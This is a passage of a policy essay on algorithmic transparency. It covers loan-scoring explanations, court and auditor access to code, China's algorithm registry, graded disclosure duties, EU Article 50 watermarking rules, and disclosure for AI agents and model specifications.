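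The comparison is less helpful for the refused applicant. Film studios could see that people were copying their films, but an applicant who loses a loan because of a faulty or discriminatory score sees only the refusal, and she needs some information before she can hold anyone responsible. Shen's argument is also narrower than it first appears, because Shen takes transparency to mean disclosing source code, inputs and outputs in advance, which is different from giving reasons after a decision. Shen even lists explanation among the after-the-fact measures that computer scientists favour, so a supporter of the ARCC clause could accept most of the argument.

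Xu Feng supports limited transparency, with non-disclosure as the default. The exceptions are algorithms with a monopoly position, since people can't avoid them, and algorithms that provide general public services with public money, since taxpayers have a right to know what they paid for. Even then, Xu would have companies publish a plain description instead of code, covering the algorithm's assumptions and limits, logic, type, function, designer, risks and any major changes. One model is American guidance for automated investment advisers, under which an adviser might have to warn clients that its algorithm may rebalance their accounts without regard to market conditions.

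This suits an investor choosing between advisers, but it is of little use to a refused applicant. She would learn that the bank scores income, payment history and length of employment, but not that it refused her because of one missed payment. Xu leaves open whether customers should have a right to an explanation, and would require designers to explain an algorithm's logic only to public authorities. Xu's default also rests partly on the observation that people did not demand full disclosure of earlier algorithms, but that doesn't show they were right not to.

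### Inspection by courts and auditors

The best case for access to code comes from criminal trials. Zhang Peizheng (張培錚, 2025), in *論刑事算法開示制度* ("On a system for disclosing algorithms in criminal cases"), points out that investigators use algorithms to identify suspects and analyse DNA, usually without disclosing them to the defence, and calls for a special disclosure procedure. One of Zhang's examples is FST, a program that New York City's crime laboratory used on mixtures of several people's DNA. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the laboratory to give the defence the program's source code. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program dropped some data from its calculations in ways that users might not notice. A statement of reasons would hardly have revealed this, since its writers might not have known about the problem.

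Inspection can also address one of Shen's better points, that someone who has read a published rule still can't know whether it was applied to her. Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a remedy in a paper that Shen co-translated into Chinese. Before making any decisions, the bank uses a mathematical function to turn its program and weights into a short string of characters, which it publishes. Nobody can work back from the string to the model, but any change to the model would produce a different string. If an applicant sues, the judge receives the model in confidence, checks that it matches the published string, and runs her data through it. If the result differs from the decision she received, the bank did not follow its own model.

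To examine a trained model, inspectors need the weights and some information about the training data as well as the code. Permission to run test cases is often the most useful form of access. Without reading the code, an auditor can submit two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores.

Governments have been cautious about demanding source code. A 2017 New York City bill would have made city agencies publish the source code of systems they used for policing, penalties and services, but the council replaced this requirement with a task force before passing the bill. China requires companies to register certain algorithms. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), a think tank, found that companies had to list their data sets and assess their own security, but that the government did not appear to gain direct access to the code.

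Cao's signed texts contain no reply to the case for inspection. On its ARCC page, the institute recommends "algorithmic audit" twice, once to make AI understandable and once to find and remove bias, so its preference for explanation need not exclude inspection. But it doesn't specify who would carry out the audits or what the auditors could see. An outside auditor with access to the weights could check whether a bank's reasons were true, but if the bank only audited itself, the applicant would have to trust the bank.

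## Who should be told what: graded transparency duties

A refused loan applicant, a banking regulator and an outside auditor need different information about the bank's scoring model, so lawmakers can vary transparency duties by recipient. They can also vary them by use and risk, or by a company's place in the supply chain from the model's developer to the final user. Tencent Research Institute recommended varying disclosure by recipient, in texts that don't name Cao as an author. Cao isn't known to have signed any text on varying duties by use and risk. He discussed the supply chain in his November 2025 essay on AI transparency.

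### Users, regulators and auditors

The ARCC clause on "differential transparency" is a single sentence, but Jason Si was more concrete in his 2019 article for the World Economic Forum. Users may not care about the algorithms behind a product, he wrote, but regulators need to know the technical details in depth. Users should still get easily understood explanations of decisions made or assisted by AI. Si also thought that technology companies should be required to give customers the basic facts that ARCC lists about a system, which is a notable concession from a Tencent executive.

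The right-hand column below is an illustration that applies the recommendations of Si and the institute to the refused loan.

| Recipient | What Si and the institute recommended | What the bank might provide |
|---|---|---|
| User | The system's purpose, function, limits and impact, and a plain explanation of the decision | Notice that software scored her, and the reason: one missed payment cost her 5 points |
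| Regulator | Deep technical detail | The formula or weights, a description of the training data, and error rates for different groups |
| Auditor | Audits, with no details of access | Confidential access to the model and permission to run test applications |

In its April 2020 slides, Tencent Research Institute called this transparency "differential and reasonable" and listed several considerations for deciding how much to disclose. If the audience has little technical knowledge, the bank should simplify its explanation, but it has no reason to leave anything out. Data privacy, however, can justify withholding information, because describing similar borrowers to an applicant might reveal those borrowers' finances. Safety can too, for instance if the details would show criminals how to get past a fraud check.

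These two reasons, like intellectual property, are much weaker when the recipient must keep the information confidential. The slides don't separate recipients who have that duty from those who don't, so a company could cite intellectual property to refuse an auditor as readily as a competitor.

The list of recipients also omits "deployers", the companies that use a developer's model in their own products and deal with the public. AI Singapore (2026) includes them in a report on a roundtable of regulators, practitioners and academics. A bank that buys scores from an agency such as SCHUFA is a deployer and needs information of its own. The roundtable also considered whether information should come before or after a decision. The applicant needs it at both points, because she can avoid an automated decision only if she hears about it beforehand, and the bank can give reasons only once it has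 decided.

### China's algorithm registry

China has tried out grading by recipient on a large scale. Under its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, companies must register algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and the public sees a much shorter version of each filing than the government does. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined the first thirty filings, which included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. The public version was usually one page with six short answers. Weibo, a social network, described its list of popular searches roughly like this:

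popularity = (searches + discussion + sharing) × interaction rate

Sheehan and Du point out that an outsider could almost have guessed this. They worked out from screenshots in the registry's user manual that the regulator asked for much more. Besides the list of data sets and the security assessment, companies had to state whether the algorithm used biometric or other personal information.

An Jincheng registered an account and looked at the form itself in December 2022. The form required details of the company and basic facts about the algorithm, but the fields for the model and its training data were optional. The form is more direct evidence than a manual, so the regulator may often have received less than Sheehan and Du supposed. China has since extended registration to generative AI services under rules from 2023.

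A regulator also has to understand what it receives. According to a report that Sheehan and Du cite, ByteDance employees who met officials from the internet regulator had to use metaphors and simplified language. Differential transparency relies on the regulator to use technical detail on everyone else's behalf, and the officials at that meeting apparently couldn't. Sheehan and Du see the registry as a start, because it at least shows officials what they don't know and gives them a basis for demanding more.

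The registry would do little for the loan applicant in any case. It wouldn't normally cover a bank's private credit model, and the government doesn't invite citizens to assess registered algorithms for bias. Model cards, short descriptions that some developers publish with their models, are closer to what she needs because many compare a model's performance across demographic groups.

### Grading by use and risk

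A wrong credit score that deprives someone of a home is more serious than a wrong film recommendation that wastes an evening. The institute took up grading in its explainable AI report of January 2022, but no known record attributes the report's recommendations to Cao. His closest known connection to them is a public forum that Tencent's AI Lab and the institute organised six weeks later. According to the programme in Jiqizhixin (2022), a Chinese technology news outlet, he moderated a panel on trustworthy AI whose topics included the "legal requirements" of explainable AI. His colleague Wang Huanchao (王焕超) was one of two speakers presenting Tencent's own work in the field. Cao was evidently involved with the subject, but his views can't be inferred from his role as moderator.

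Liu Ye (刘烨), a legal scholar at Tongji University, grades transparency duties by both recipient and use. In *揭开"算法的面纱"* ("Lifting the veil of the algorithm"), Liu Ye (2023) distinguishes notices to particular people, disclosure to the public and filings with the authorities, and adjusts the standard of explanation for fields such as medicine, recommendation and finance. This seems sensible, because a doctor checking an AI diagnosis might need to see which part of a scan the software reacted to, while someone scrolling through videos mainly needs to know how to turn the recommendations off.

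Graded duties are difficult to set because somebody has to decide in advance which uses are risky. The delivery company Meituan used an algorithm to predict how long its riders would need for each order. A risk-based scheme might well have classed this as logistics and imposed only light duties. The Chinese press then reported that the predicted times were putting pressure on riders and endangering traffic. The EU's AI Act has the same weakness in principle because it lists high-risk uses by name, although its list does cover software that allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits.

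### Soft, neutral and rigid duties

An recounts the Meituan case for another reason, to argue that transparency can restrain a company even when nobody can hold it liable. He thinks a legal claim against Meituan would have been hard to win, yet the company disclosed and improved the algorithm to protect its reputation. The case supports him only partly, because journalists had to expose the problem first.

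Cao's scheme grades duties by how strictly they bind, a question Chinese regulators had found hard to settle. Guidance of September 2021 said that algorithms "should" be transparent, and the draft rules on recommendation algorithms were similarly mandatory. The final rules of December 2021 only "encourage" companies to make their ranking and recommendation more transparent.

An applies two tests to each duty. The first is whether it mainly produces evidence and better algorithms, which other measures could also achieve, or directly protects people's freedom and dignity. A borrower who never learns how a bank's software judged her, for example, can't adjust her behaviour or develop as she otherwise might. Duties that directly protect people should be more strictly binding. The second test is whether complying depends on the technology for explaining models. If it does, the law should leave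 room for technical differences.

The two tests produce three kinds of norm:

- **Soft norms** cover publishing source code and choosing readable models. A company may decline, but it should explain why.
- **Neutral norms** cover the right to explanation, registration, impact assessments and audits. The procedure is strict, while the content depends on the model.
- **Rigid norms** cover the duty to tell people that an algorithm is making the decision. This needs no explanation technology, so An sees no reason for exceptions.

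He models the right to explanation on a shareholder's right to inspect a company's accounts. The company has 15 days to answer a shareholder's request and must justify a refusal, and a court can settle the dispute. The bank could not refuse to tell an applicant who controls the algorithm or what effects it has. In principle, it would also have to explain why she got this result and what she could change to get a different one, describe similar applicants, and tell her whether her case is too unusual for the software to judge accurately. If she asked how the whole model works, the bank could refuse because of the technical cost.

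This is a clear improvement on the institute's phrase "where appropriate", because the company no longer has the last word on what is appropriate. But a judge would still have to decide whether a technical excuse is genuine, and the company would have most of the expertise. An is also too lenient about audits. He would let the company, the assessor and the auditor work out what information the audit requires, and a company with something to hide could use that freedom to keep it from the auditor.

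His rigid duty to give notice is the most convincing part. A company that fails to give notice now risks only a modest fine. An would allow people to have an official decision annulled if the authority used an algorithm without telling them, and would make companies liable as if they had sold a product without a proper warning. A plain notice that software is making the decision also avoids most of Shen Weiwei's objections to disclosure in advance.

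### Watermarks and the supply chain

Cao's November 2025 essay describes a discussion in the EU about dividing the work of marking AI-generated content. Under the division being discussed, model developers would embed watermarks, and application developers would leave them in place and help with detection.

One well-known method for text, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in 2023, shows why the division makes sense. Before the model picks each word, a secret key and the preceding word determine a random-looking split of the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. The model then slightly favours green words. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green words and calculate

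z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

where T is the number of words and G the number of green ones. Human writers, who don't know the split, use about half of each. If a 200-word passage contains 130 green words, z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Fewer than 20 in a million human-written passages would score that high.

Now suppose an application has a second, unmarked model rewrite half of the passage. The green count falls to about 115 and z to 2.1. About 2 in 100 human-written passages would score that high by chance, so a platform that treated the score as proof would wrongly accuse many people. The model developer is best placed to embed the mark because it controls how the model picks words, but an application developer can damage the mark afterwards.

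Article 50 of the AI Act divides the work differently. Its duties for providers and deployers took effect in August 2026, as Daws (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*. A "provider", a company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. A "deployer", which uses the system, must disclose deepfakes. It must also disclose AI-generated text that it publishes to inform people on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. A company that builds a writing app on someone else's model is usually a provider too, so it must by law mark text even though it may not control how the model picks words. The division that Cao describes would help to close this gap between duty and control.

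The European Commission published a code of practice on these duties in June 2026. Signatories agree to combine imperceptible watermarks with digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Metadata is a record attached to the file, and the signature reveals tampering. A screenshot of a picture loses the metadata but may keep the watermark, which is a good reason to use both. The code is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). Breaches of Article 50 itself can bring fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission had proposed extra time for systems already on the market, so older ones may start marking their output later.

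Some model developers are already adapting. In August 2026 Anthropic set out how it would mark text from its model Claude, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, and experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, give a larger role to platforms. The company that generates the content adds a visible label in many cases and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms check uploads for the hidden label and, if they find one, tell users that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the uploader has declared the content AI-generated, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected of being AI-generated. The rules also forbid anyone to maliciously remove or forge labels.

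Cao's suggestion that detection tools should go to large platforms fits this arrangement well. A platform can check millions of uploads, and limiting access improves security because a forger with a detector could keep editing a text until the watermark disappeared. But Tencent, his employer at the time, runs such platforms and would have gained from having the tools. Teachers, journalists and small websites would have to trust the platforms' labels. A compromise would be to let anyone submit a limited number of texts for checking while keeping the key secret.

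### Agents and model specifications

Watermarks are of little use when an AI system acts without producing much content. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, can book a table or submit hundreds of complaints through a web form, and its clicks can't be watermarked. Cao asks in the essay whether such actions also need labels, but leaves the question open. Alan Chan, whose talk the essay draws on, had proposed with colleagues in 2024 giving agents identifiers and logging their activity. Article 50 covers part of the problem by requiring that people be told they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. The requirement applies to an agent that phones a restaurant, but less clearly to one that fills in the restaurant's booking form.

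The essay also discusses model specifications, public documents in which a developer states how its model should and should not behave. OpenAI has published one since 2024, and Anthropic has a comparable "constitution" for Claude. Cao is cautious about making such documents compulsory or tying them to legal liability. A good argument for his caution is that if a company could be sued whenever its model broke a published rule, its lawyers would make the rules as vague as possible, and readers would learn less than they do now. This argument is weaker against a requirement only to publish, though a compulsory document could also become a formality.

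Grading disclosure by recipient offers a compromise here. Under the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which is separate from the code on marking content, developers of the most capable models agree to give the EU's AI Office a specification of how each model should behave. This includes the principles the model should follow and the subjects on which it should refuse instructions. The regulator can then ask for more precision than a company would willingly publish.

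Cao concedes that the public can hardly verify whether companies keep their commitments, a problem that applies to almost every disclosure in a graded system. Companies in China, for example, had to audit their recommendation algorithms regularly. In a 2022 Chinese commentary translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, an IT professional argued that even a regulator would find it hard to tell whether a real audit had taken place, because an algorithm's effects appear only statistically, over a long time and across many users. He also needed some effort to find the switches for turning off personalised recommendations in several major apps. After he turned off recommendations on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, the app's "Select" page showed him no more than three new items a day.

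Chatbots are easier to check than most systems, since anyone can question them and compare the answers with the specification. In 2025 Jifan Zhang and colleagues gave a very large set of difficult requests to twelve models from several companies. They found more than 70,000 cases in which the models' behaviour diverged sharply, and often traced the divergence to contradictions or gaps in the specifications. Outsiders can't do this with a bank's credit model unless the bank lets them run test cases. Even with a chatbot, they can't tell from its answers how the company trained it or what the company does with unreleased versions.

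For those matters the law can at least punish false statements. California has done so since January 2026 for the safety frameworks that large AI developers must publish. A company faces a penalty if it makes materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its own framework, but it is not automatically liable when its model does harm. The same approach would suit model specifications. It would also meet much of Cao's concern about liability, because a company that honestly reported its model's failures would have little to fear. Proving a statement false would still take inside knowledge, so California's law also protects certain employees who report violations. An auditor with access to the company's records could also provide that knowledge.
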